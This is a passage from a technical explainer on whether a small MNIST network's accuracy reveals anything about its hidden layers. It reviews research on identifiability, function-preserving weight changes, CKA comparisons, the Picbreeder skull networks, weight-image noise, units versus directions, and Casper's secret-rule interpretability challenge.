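Test accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. Papyan and colleagues found that networks kept improving on new images while they collapsed, which suggests a link. But Hong and Ling (2024) showed in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* that a shallow ReLU network can collapse its training images into perfect clusters and still do badly on new ones if the data contain too much noise relative to signal.

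### Recovering the factors behind the images

A theorem about cross-entropy comes closest to what Sanderson hoped for. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that every image is generated from a few underlying factors. For a handwritten digit, these might be slant, stroke thickness and the size of a loop. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the last-layer activations of a network trained only on class labels are a linear function of these factors. A person could then find a direction in that layer for each factor, even though nobody labeled the factors.

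Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network gets its probabilities from a softmax, which exponentiates each output's weighted sum and divides by the total. The theorem assumes that the factors of each class c cluster around a centre v_c, with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the clusters are. For two equally common classes c and k, the true log-odds are then

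log [p(c|z) / p(k|z)] = κ(v_c − v_k)·z.

The softmax network's log-odds are (w_c − w_k)·a, because the total cancels. At the lowest possible cross-entropy the network's probabilities match the true ones, so

(w_c − w_k)·a = κ(v_c − v_k)·z

for every pair of classes. These equations are linear, and with enough classes they force a to be a linear function of z. Ten digits provide nine independent equations, so the theorem covers at most nine factors.

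Simulations support this when the data fit the assumptions. With five factors, a linear readout of the learned activations explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the factors for 100 classes and 97.5 percent for ten. When Reizinger and colleagues made the 100 clusters much tighter, the figure dropped to 65.5 percent. Tighter clusters should be easier to classify, so accuracy probably rose even though the readout recovered the factors less well.

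They also trained feedforward networks to name the object in computer-generated images. On a set of simple shapes, a linear readout of the hidden layer predicted an object's size with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.62 from the pixels. This is good evidence that classifiers can retain more information than they need to predict the labels. It is less clear how much of this comes from training, because the comparison included no untrained network, and random layers can also make information easier to read. A further test on photographs did include untrained networks, and a linear readout of those networks could already predict some factors, such as brightness.

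Sanderson's network fails several of the theorem's assumptions:

- **The cost.** He used squared error with a separate sigmoid for each output. Even if every output equalled the true probability p, its weighted sum would be log[p/(1 − p)]. The term 1 − p adds up the other nine digits, so the sum is not linear in z and the argument breaks down.
- **The minimum.** The theorem needs the lowest cost that any continuous function of the image could achieve. Two layers of 16 units can't compute every such function, and Sanderson describes his result as a local minimum.
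- **The data.** Nobody knows whether handwriting comes from nine or fewer factors that cluster equally tightly around each digit, and it seems unlikely.

A different 96 percent network, trained with cross-entropy, would pass the first of these tests but would still have to pass the other two. Coming close to the minimum is not enough. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that networks can come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have entirely dissimilar representations. The paper also finds a stricter measure under which closeness does imply similar representations, but test accuracy is much cruder than either measure.

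Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, adapt the theory to a process they liken to MNIST, where a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. The factors in their model are never negative and are usually small. If the layer has at least as many units as factors, the part of it that affects the answer is again linear in the factors, and any spare dimensions can contain anything. With fewer units than factors, the best solution is generally nonlinear.

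They also prove that every unit tracks exactly one factor if the number of units equals the number of factors, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. In their simulations, ReLU units slowly came to track single factors, while units that could go negative continued to track mixtures of factors. The proof shows that classification alone can produce easily described units, but Sanderson's network doesn't meet its conditions. Although his sigmoid units are never negative, there are 16 of them for at most nine factors, and nothing in his cost function favours small activations.

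### A better score with a less informative layer

The more accurate of two networks can have the less informative hidden layer. Umar and Laio (2026) found such a case in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. They gave two networks, each with 20 hidden units, the same artificial task of predicting a number from 200 inputs. The true answer was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. One network had ReLU units, and the other was linear. The linear network had the lower test error at almost every training set size, as it should when the true relationship is linear, but its hidden layer was less informative.

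Their measure of informativeness finds each test input's nearest neighbour in one network's hidden activations, then checks how close the same pair is in the other network's. Neighbours in the ReLU layer predicted neighbours in the linear layer better than the reverse.

Umar and Laio attribute this to the greater expressive power of nonlinear networks, but their theory suggests a more specific reason. A linear network with one output, trained from small starting weights, tends to reduce its hidden layer to a single direction, so each of the 20 units carries the prediction multiplied by a constant. This is ideal for the task but leaves out everything else about the input. The linear layer is therefore "less informative" about the inputs in general, but no worse at carrying the correct answer.

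They also compared pairs of identical linear networks trained on separate samples of data. When there are α training examples per input dimension and α is above 1, the correlation between what the two hidden layers compute is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)),

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. With three examples per dimension, ρ is 0.67 at a ratio of 1 and 0.91 at a ratio of 5. Test error in this range was the same at both ratios, so it gave no hint of how closely the hidden layers agreed. The formula assumes that the two samples vary along the same directions, and simulations matched it well.

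The reversal may not carry over to digits. Umar and Laio demonstrated it on an artificial regression task, and their MNIST runs, which they call preliminary, examined only how wrong training labels affect agreement between networks. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), an earlier study they wrote with others, compared hidden layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In that study, the less informative representation had the higher test error.

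## Can networks with the same accuracy have different hidden layers?

Networks with the same accuracy can have very different hidden layers. One can even change a trained network's hidden activations without changing its outputs, so its accuracy stays the same. How much this matters in practice depends on which of the possible networks training tends to find, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Changes that leave every output the same

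A function-preserving change is a change to the weights that leaves the output for every input the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe several:

- Reorder the units in a layer. If each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sums.
- Rescale a ReLU unit. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this. An activation of 2 with an outgoing weight of 3 becomes an activation of 20 with an outgoing weight of 0.3, and contributes 6 either way.
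- Duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
- Add a unit with any incoming weights at all and outgoing weights of zero.

Networks with the same accuracy can also differ in weights that have no effect on MNIST images. The corner pixels of these images are always black, for example, so the weights on them multiply zero. Changing those weights changes how they look when plotted as an image, but it doesn't change any activation as long as the corners stay black.

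Reordering the units only changes their labels, but rescaling them or adding new ones can change how similar two images' activations are in the layer. One added unit with huge incoming weights can dominate the layer's activations even though no later unit uses it.

Sanderson's network has less of this freedom. Its 16 units per layer can go in any of about 21 trillion orders, but rescaling fails because doubling the input to a sigmoid doesn't double its output. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), though, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's biases are adjusted to compensate. A unit that was high for a loop is then low for one, and the two colours in its weight image are swapped. A layer of 16 has room for duplicate or unused units only if some of its units are redundant.

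In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that, for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units (the sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1) and no redundant units, the only weight changes that preserve the network's function are reordering the hidden units and reversing their signs. The function of such a network therefore determines its weights almost completely. Accuracy determines much less, since equally accurate networks can make different errors, and their ten outputs can differ even when they give the same answer.

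### Four networks that all add two numbers

A small example shows how much hidden layers can differ between networks that compute the same function. Each network adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, using two linear hidden units, which output their weighted sums unchanged.

The simplest solution copies the inputs. For the input (3, 1), the hidden values are (3, 1), and the readout weights (1, 1) give 3 + 1 = 4. Another solution computes the sum in one hidden unit and the difference in the other. Its hidden values for the same input are (4, 2), and the readout weights (1, 0) also give 4. Two more solutions change only what the second unit does:

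| Network | Hidden units | Readout weights | Hidden values for (3, 1) | Hidden values for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Sum and difference | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, −2) |
| Sum and large difference | x₁ + x₂ and 10(x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0) | (4, 20) | (4, −20) |
| Sum only | x₁ + x₂ and 0 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

All four networks output x₁ + x₂ for every input. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same hidden values in the sum-only network, but their hidden values are 40 units apart in the network with the large difference.

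Researchers often compare hidden layers with centered kernel alignment, or CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. To compute it, they subtract each unit's average activation and then work out a similarity for every pair of images, by multiplying the two images' activations unit by unit and adding up the products. If K_ij is the similarity of images i and j in one layer and L_ij is their similarity in the other, then

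CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

The score is 1 when the two tables of similarities are proportional. Reordering the units, rotating the whole layer or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score.

If the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, CKA between the copy network and the sum-and-difference network is exactly 1, even though they have no hidden unit in common, because one layer is a reflected and enlarged version of the other. CKA between the sum-only network and the one with the large difference is 0.01, even though their outputs always agree. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA score without matching units, or a low one while computing the same thing.

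### What fixes the hidden layer of a linear network

Braun and colleagues worked out the complete set of optimal solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network has hidden weights W₁ and output weights W₂, and its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. It has the lowest possible squared error on the training data when

W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx,

where Σ_xx records how the inputs vary together and Σ_yx how the targets vary with the inputs. The condition involves only the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The copy network becomes the sum-and-difference network in this way, with

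Q = [1 1; 1 −1].

The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, such as x₁ − x₂ above, if the output weights on them are zero or make them cancel. The hidden activations can therefore form almost any pattern. Braun and colleagues showed this with a task that places 16 items in a hierarchy, where a pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. They found an optimal network whose hidden activations for the 16 items form a picture of an elephant when plotted.

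Networks with equally low error on new data can still have different hidden layers. The error on any image depends on the output W₂W₁x, and Q cancels there too. Braun and colleagues selected the optimal networks that also did best on a second, unseen dataset, and their hidden layers could still vary. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its inputs doesn't determine the hidden layer either, because that tolerance also depends only on the product W₂W₁.

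Noise in the weights is different. If N₁ and N₂ are small random errors in the two sets of weights, the output changes by

(W₂ + N₂)(W₁ + N₁)x − W₂W₁x = N₂W₁x + W₂N₁x + N₂N₁x.

The activations W₁x multiply the errors in the output weights, and the output weights multiply the errors in the hidden weights. A network with large activations or large output weights therefore has more error in its output. The term N₂N₁x adds the same amount of error to every network of a given size.

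Suppose every weight in the four adding networks has an independent error with variance s². For the input (3, 1), errors in the copy network's output weights add a variance of (3² + 1²)s² = 10s². Errors in the hidden weights give each of the two hidden values a variance of 10s², and both values reach the output, which adds 20s². The total is 30s². It is also 30s² for the sum-and-difference network, but 426s² for the network with the large difference. The sum-only network, which represents only what the task needs, is the most robust of the four, with a total of 26s².

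Braun and colleagues prove the general version. The linear networks that best withstand weight noise are those with the smallest total of squared activations and squared output weights. In these networks, the training data completely determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, but the layer can be rotated, so individual units can differ between networks. Adding noise to the weights can distinguish a robust network from a fragile one with the same outputs, and therefore the same test accuracy.

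### Two elephants made of digits

The linear theory doesn't cover networks like Sanderson's, but Braun and colleagues also experimented on MNIST. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and recorded each unit's activation for 1,024 training images. These activations form a square grid, with images along one side and units along the other. They then used optimization to adjust the network until the grid looked like a picture of two elephants, while requiring that the predicted label of every training image stay the same.

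The elephants show that the network's answers on the training set barely constrain what its hidden activations look like. They don't show this for new digits, because the requirement covered only training images and Braun and colleagues give no test accuracy for the elephant network.

The layer's width is part of the explanation. Each of the ten output sums is a weighted sum of the layer's 1,024 activations. If the output weights stay fixed, an image's activations can change along 1,014 independent directions without affecting any of those sums, although ReLU limits how far they can change because it prevents negative activations. Sanderson's last hidden layer has only six such directions, because its 16 activations feed ten outputs. It would be hard to draw an elephant with six, and the activations must also carry most of the information about the digit, as in any accurate network.

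In a further experiment, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks of the same size from eight random starts, then changed them in ways that preserve their outputs and therefore can't affect accuracy. The changes scrambled the similarities between the images' hidden representations, so the hidden layer no longer visibly grouped the digits by class. With almost no noise added to the weights, the original and altered networks had the same test error. As the noise grew, the networks with rescaled or unused units got worse faster than the originals. Unused units do harm because noise makes their outgoing weights nonzero. Networks with duplicated units held up better, since the errors in the copies partly average out.

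Nonlinear networks with the same test accuracy can therefore also have very different hidden layers. But Braun and colleagues built the altered networks deliberately, and no one would expect gradient descent to produce the elephant pattern.

### Networks that learned the digits in a different order

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) compared 20 pairs of small convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes and then on 5 to 9 for ten passes, while the other trained on the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence, for up to 10,000 weight updates.

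Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched once both had at least 97 percent test accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met both criteria. Mutlu then compared the networks in each pair at the second convolutional layer and the 128-unit hidden layer after it, using a "history score" equal to 1 minus the CKA averaged over the two layers. The matched pairs' scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.212, with a mean of 0.139, which corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.86. The networks in a matched pair classified 3.1 percent of the images differently.

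More training together did not bring the layers closer. In five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates, the mean history score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. Five pairs is too few to show that the score rises, and Mutlu claims only that it doesn't fall towards zero. The effect also doesn't depend on splitting the digits into two groups. When the two early tasks were upright digits and digits turned by 90 degrees, all five pairs matched in accuracy, and their mean score was 0.162.

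It is hard to tell whether 0.139 is large without a baseline from pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but differed in something trivial, such as the random start or the sequence of images. Everything except the early training was identical within Mutlu's pairs, so the early training did cause the difference. But training can amplify small disturbances, and shuffling the images might also have produced a score of 0.139. In that case the number would reflect ordinary variation between training runs rather than a specific effect of task order. Comparing trained and untrained layers would provide a reference point at the other end of the scale, by showing the CKA of layers that have little learning in common.

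The baseline matters less for whether equally accurate networks differ inside, because they differ on this measure whatever the cause. It is unclear how meaningful the difference is. CKA can change when single ReLU units are rescaled, even though this rescaling has no effect on what the network does. Mutlu also averaged each convolutional channel over the whole image before comparing, which hides any differences in where the channels respond.

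The disagreement rate shows that these networks also classify some images differently. After 10,000 updates, the two groups had average error rates of 1.40 and 1.52 percent. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the average disagreement could be at most 2.92 percent, and it was 2.74 percent. If these rates all come from the same images, the paired networks shared almost none of their errors, which would be surprising because most networks misclassify certain badly written digits. Mutlu may have measured disagreement on the smaller set of 2,000 test images also used for CKA, where the error rates could be higher.

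To check whether the layers hold the same information about the digits, Mutlu also trained new linear readouts on the 128-unit layer. With 500 labeled examples per digit, the readouts for the two histories differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points. With 25 examples per digit, the gap was about one point, though not quite statistically significant. The layers seem to hold roughly the same information in different arrangements, and one arrangement may be slightly easier to learn from when there are few examples.

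### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary gradient descent tends to produce disorganised hidden layers even when the outputs are perfect. The paper calls this fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, with one reusable piece for each concept.

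Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the image. A hidden unit's activations over all positions also form an image, so every layer can be seen, unlike in Sanderson's network.

Kumar and colleagues began their comparison with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 images, and the site produced variations by randomly altering the networks that generated them, sometimes adding units or connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into an ordinary layered one that does the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layered design but new random weights, to reproduce the picture, which it did almost perfectly.

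The hidden units of the two networks looked very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks, and symmetry emerged only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or closed an eye, and the result was still recognisably a skull. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast. For example, changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without moving the rest of the apple. These results fit well with Braun and colleagues' theory, in which disturbing the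 weights reveals differences that don't show in the outputs.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was just as orderly in directions that don't line up with its units. When they redrew each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, the pictures became slightly more organised but nothing like the evolved ones. They also disturbed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the layer is rotated, and the trained network's skull image still lost its shape. The disorder also persisted in networks made only of ReLU units.

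The two skull networks are strong evidence that networks can agree on practically every possible input and still be organised very differently. They are weaker evidence about gradient descent in general, because they differ in much more than the algorithm that set their weights. The evolved network started simple and grew, and people who like symmetrical pictures chose every step. Its units also use a mixture of activation functions, including a bell curve that turns left-right position directly into a symmetrical pattern. The trained network used the same mixture, but in a design made to fit the evolved network's solution.

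Kumar and colleagues make several of these points themselves. They report an earlier study in which evolving networks toward a fixed target picture, without human choices, produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder did. This suggests that the goal contributed more to the bloat than the algorithm did. They also suggest that a network trained on many skulls might discover that skulls are symmetrical. MNIST is closer to that case, with about 6,000 examples of each digit, so the skull example doesn't show that a digit classifier must be fractured.

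### Replies to the skull

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent can find the orderly kind of solution. They kept the evolved network's wiring, gave its adjustable weights new random values and trained it. Some runs produced partly organised units with left-right symmetry, but none recovered the evolved solution, and the outcome depended heavily on the settings. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original evolved wiring, before converting it to layers, all three runs failed even to draw the skull.

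Do and colleagues then looked for order that redundant units were hiding. They trained an ordinary layered network, searched each layer for pairs of units with nearly identical activation pictures, removed one unit from each pair and retrained the rest. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had simpler and more symmetrical pictures. Some of the fracture in the original network was therefore duplication, much like the function-preserving kind, and could be removed without losing the image.

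They scored the weight test by altering each non-zero weight in turn and asking a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about pictures, whether the image still showed the object. The score is the fraction of weights that pass. Networks pruned by similarity scored above zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three. The number of layers also affected the score, and the best number was different for each picture. The vision-language model is an imperfect judge, but the results suggest that gradient descent can reach partly orderly solutions under favourable conditions and usually does not otherwise.

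Kumar and colleagues had suspected that an open-ended search like Picbreeder might be necessary to produce regular hidden units, but two of the original researchers have since softened that view. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained butterfly networks by gradient descent with an added penalty on irregular activations. The output was nearly identical to that of a network without the penalty, but the hidden units were visibly more regular. This is a cleaner comparison than the skull networks because both butterfly networks were trained by gradient descent and had the same layered design.

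In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) accepts the hypothesis and offers a theoretical account of it, without experiments. Thomas argues that training on outputs alone doesn't determine how the hidden layer encodes its input, because the encoding can change without changing the outputs if later stages compensate. The matrix Q makes exactly this kind of change in the linear example. This explains why training needn't produce an orderly encoding, but not why gradient descent would tend to produce a disorderly one.

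### Does ordinary training lead to similar networks?

Training may not pick at random among the many equally accurate networks. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out how a network reaches its solution, and that gradient descent may favour solutions with special properties even when the cost function doesn't reward them, an effect called implicit regularization. They trained their own MNIST networks from small random weights, and the hidden layers clearly grouped images by digit before the researchers altered them.

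A short calculation for the linear adding networks shows why small starting weights matter. Let u_j be the list of incoming weights of hidden unit j, and v_j its outgoing weight. If e is the target minus the output, a small step of gradient descent adds ηe v_j x to u_j and ηe (u_j·x) to v_j. For any two hidden units j and k, the products u_j·u_k and v_j v_k then both change by

ηe (v_j u_k·x + v_k u_j·x),

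if the steps are small enough to ignore terms in η². The difference u_j·u_k − v_j v_k therefore stays the same throughout training. If all weights start near zero, it starts near zero and remains there.

Most of the adding networks violate this condition. In the network with the large difference, pairing the second unit with itself gives 200 − 0 = 200. In the copy network, pairing the two units gives 0 − 1 = −1. Training from tiny weights can't reach either network. It can reach a slightly rescaled version of the sum-only network, with incoming weights of about 0.84 and an outgoing weight of about 1.19. It can also reach versions in which both hidden units share the sum. In all of these versions the hidden layer represents only the sum, so CKA between them is 1, but the roles of the individual units still depend on the random starting weights.

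Large starting weights remove the guarantee. A hidden unit that starts with large incoming weights and almost no outgoing weight can keep most of its incoming weights, because nothing in the task reduces them. The calculation also assumes linear units. It still holds for a single ReLU unit taken with itself, but not for Sanderson's sigmoids.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion with a different argument. The hypothesis is that different networks come to represent the world in the same way. The proof concerns deep linear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. With steps of finite size, it behaves as if the cost included an extra penalty on the size of the gradient. In a linear network, the gradient for the output weights grows with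 the activations, and the gradient for the hidden weights grows with the output weights, so the penalty favours much the same networks as robustness to weight noise does.

The theorem states that at any global minimum of the penalised cost, the networks learn the same representation up to rotation and scale, even with different architectures and differently transformed inputs. Mutlu's matched pairs had an average CKA of 0.86, below the 1 that such a match would give, so the theorem's conclusion need not hold for ordinary MNIST training. This result is consistent with the theorem because Mutlu's networks were nonlinear and probably not at a global minimum.

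*Learning the identity* (2026) supports a more moderate position. It studies simple networks that learn to reproduce their own input. The obvious solution is for every layer to pass the input along unchanged, but training often found layers that individually did something quite different and together restored the input. These solutions shared a characteristic structure across random starts. Many different hidden layers could compute the same function, and the training procedure mostly determined which ones the network learned. The theory behind this result describes the minima of a penalised loss like the one above, but the paper doesn't prove that training reaches them.

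There is a good case that linear networks learn similar hidden layers, and a plausible one for other networks trained in similar ways. But that similarity comes from the shared training procedure and data, so it doesn't make accuracy more informative. The random-feature networks reach the same accuracy with hidden layers that were never trained. Someone who knows that a network scores 96 percent may be able to infer that its hidden layers resemble another network's, but only if they also know how it was initialized and trained.

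Convergence is also compatible with Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis. They compared trained networks with evolved ones, so networks trained by gradient descent could all be disorganised and still resemble one another.

None of these experiments used a network as small as Sanderson's. It would take little compute to train his design from ten random starts and calculate CKA for all 45 pairs of networks at each hidden layer. Comparing each trained layer with its untrained version would give the scale that Mutlu's experiment lacks, and matching individual units between runs would show whether the same blobs appear in each run.

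## Do random-looking weights mean there is no structure inside?

Random-looking weight images are weak evidence that a network contains nothing a person could describe. Some of the apparent randomness is left over from before training and doesn't affect the network's output on any MNIST image. Structure can also lie in combinations of units, which no single weight image shows. One MNIST network with about 96 percent accuracy computes a rule that fits in a sentence, yet the layer that computes it has no loop or edge detectors. But it is also easy to see too much structure, because popular methods find convincing structure even in untrained networks.

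### What the noise in a weight image consists of

As in the argument about shuffled pixels, gradient descent on a single image changes a first-layer weight wᵢ by −ηδxᵢ, where xᵢ is the brightness of its pixel. If the pixel is black, xᵢ is 0 and the weight doesn't change. A weight on a pixel that is black in every training image therefore keeps its random initial value.

Of the 784 pixels, 67 are black in all 60,000 training images, so the data never changes the weights attached to them. In Sanderson's network, these are 67 × 16 = 1,072 weights, or 8.5 percent of the first layer. MNIST centres each digit by its mass, so lopsided digits extend beyond the central 20 by 20 square into the 384 pixels around it. Ink reaches 317 of those 384 pixels at least once, but it reaches many of them only rarely, and their weights keep most of their starting noise. Up to half the area of a weight image can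 be speckled just because its pixels rarely or never contain ink.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes this noise slowly. With decay strength λ, a weight on an always-black pixel becomes

w_start × (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

after T steps. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000, about 90 percent of the noise remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 500,000. The cost function in Sanderson's lessons has no such term.

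The same formula for the weight changes also shows what training adds to the picture. Adding up the changes from every step of plain gradient descent gives

w_end = w_start − η Σ δx,

where the sum runs over every training image at every step. The learned part of a weight image is therefore a weighted sum of training digits, some added and some subtracted. Neighbouring pixels in a digit usually have similar brightness, so such a sum tends to consist of soft blobs, although similar digits can cancel and leave finer detail. Most of the pixel-to-pixel speckle must come from the random start. Anyone who saved the starting weights could subtract them and look at the learned part alone.

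The strength of the speckle depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for the starting weights. One common method draws them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Another divides those values by the square root of the number of inputs, √784 = 28, which makes the speckle 28 times fainter.

Even in the middle of the image, speckle affects a unit's weighted sum less than it seems to. Suppose a stroke covers 100 fully bright pixels whose starting weights are random with standard deviation s. Those weights typically sum to about √100 × s = 10s in magnitude, because positive and negative weights mostly cancel. If training then adds 0.5s to each weight, the additions contribute 100 × 0.5s = 50s. They would appear in the weight image only as a faint tint under speckle twice as strong, but would contribute about five times as much to the weighted sum.

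*Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a page in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example of how loosely the look of the weights is related to accuracy. A network with one hidden layer of 40 units trains for only eight passes through 21,000 images, then labels 95.3 percent of the other 49,000 correctly. According to the page, longer training would make the weight images much smoother. That fits the formula, since the learned part keeps growing while the starting noise stays the same, but the page doesn't include the smoother images. It also mentions that weights may look unstructured because the network never used them.

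### Single units and directions

Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer before it, so it can use a direction as easily as a single unit. In a made-up example, one hidden unit's activation is the strength of a loop plus the strength of a line, and another's is the strength of the loop minus that of the line. Both units mix the two features, but the next layer can recover the loop's strength as half their sum and the line's as half their difference. A network may even represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

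One reason to expect single units to be special is that the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before applying it changes what the network computes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an explanation researchers give informally for why any units are interpretable at all, and offers a more formal version.

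In an early experiment on MNIST, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that single hidden units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked up which test images gave a hidden unit its highest activations. For one unit, these were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and for another, digits with a straight diagonal stroke. They then did the same for random directions in the layer, and the images again seemed to belong together. One direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left.

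This is suggestive, but the test was very easy to pass. The published examples cover four units and four directions, with about ten images each, and the researchers judged them by eye. Some of the descriptions are loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". The images furthest out in any direction also tend to be close to one another, so they may look alike whatever the direction is. An untrained network might have produced similar sets of images, but the experiment didn't include one. It is also unclear how closely the network resembled Sanderson's, because the paper calls it convolutional but lists only fully connected networks for MNIST.

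Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, scored units instead of judging them by eye and got the opposite result. They studied AlexNet, a convolutional network for photographs, which they had trained to recognise types of places. They also assembled photographs with detailed labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, body parts and objects. For each hidden unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 percent and compared them with the regions labelled for each concept. The score was the area where the marked and labelled regions overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept, and a layer's total was the number of different concepts its units detected.

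They then rotated the layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them at right angles to one another. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the next layer can undo this change, so the network can give the same answers as before. The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer distinct detectors. If random directions were as interpretable as units, the count should have stayed about the same. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors, and complete rotations also made two other versions of AlexNet less interpretable.

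The experiment also showed that top images can be misleading. One random mixture seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked very consistent, but over the whole collection it matched heads less well than the best single unit. Rotation barely affected the layer's usefulness. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above a rotated layer, accuracy on the places task reached 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent without the rotation.

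Interpretable units can also affect what a network does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, switched off units in another convolutional network for recognising scenes. The four units most important for telling ski resorts from other places detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units reduced accuracy at that task from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Results for the other scene types were similar.

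The rotation experiment shows that units beat random directions, but a careful search might find directions that beat units. Klindt and colleagues searched a network trained on small colour photographs by grouping images with similar activations and taking the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each unit or direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most, measured using another image-recognition network. The directions scored higher than the units, but this was also true in untrained networks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the network learned that direction.

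These results don't settle whether a small MNIST network represents features in individual units or in directions across several units. Sanderson's sigmoids act on each unit separately, which favours units, but 16 units must together distinguish ten digits, which favours directions. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between units, directions and larger structures as a hypothesis to test. Looking only at the units' weight images assumes that individual units are the right choice.

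### An MNIST network with a secret rule

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a convolutional network trained to sort MNIST images into two classes by a secret rule. He disclosed that the rule was simple and that the network applied it correctly to 95.58 percent of the test images, and he gave one image of a handwritten 1 as a clue. The challenge, known as EIS VII after the post that introduced it, was to work out the rule and how the network computed it. A team solved it at a weekend hackathon.

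The network's last hidden layer has 200 units, followed by two outputs, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the larger output, so only the difference between the outputs matters. The solvers first computed the layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Two directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation. Plotted along these two directions, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms.

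To learn what the arms represented, the solvers generated images that maximized the activation of a chosen unit or direction. The images for directions were not very clear, but those for single units were more helpful. Many looked like a 1, and many others looked like the negative of a 1, dark where the digit should be bright. The first kind of unit pushed an image along one arm of the V, and the second kind pushed it along the other. When the solvers ran the clue image through the network, it landed further out on the first arm than any other image. Its negative lay in the direction of the second arm.

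From there they found the rule by trial and error. Let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i from 0 to 255, and cᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the clue image from 0 to 1. The score is

S = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5),

and an image belongs to class 0 if S is between −17,305 and −7,762. Otherwise it belongs to class 1. About 17,000 images are similar enough to the 1, and about 14,000 similar enough to its negative, to be in class 1. The remaining 29,000 or so are in class 0.

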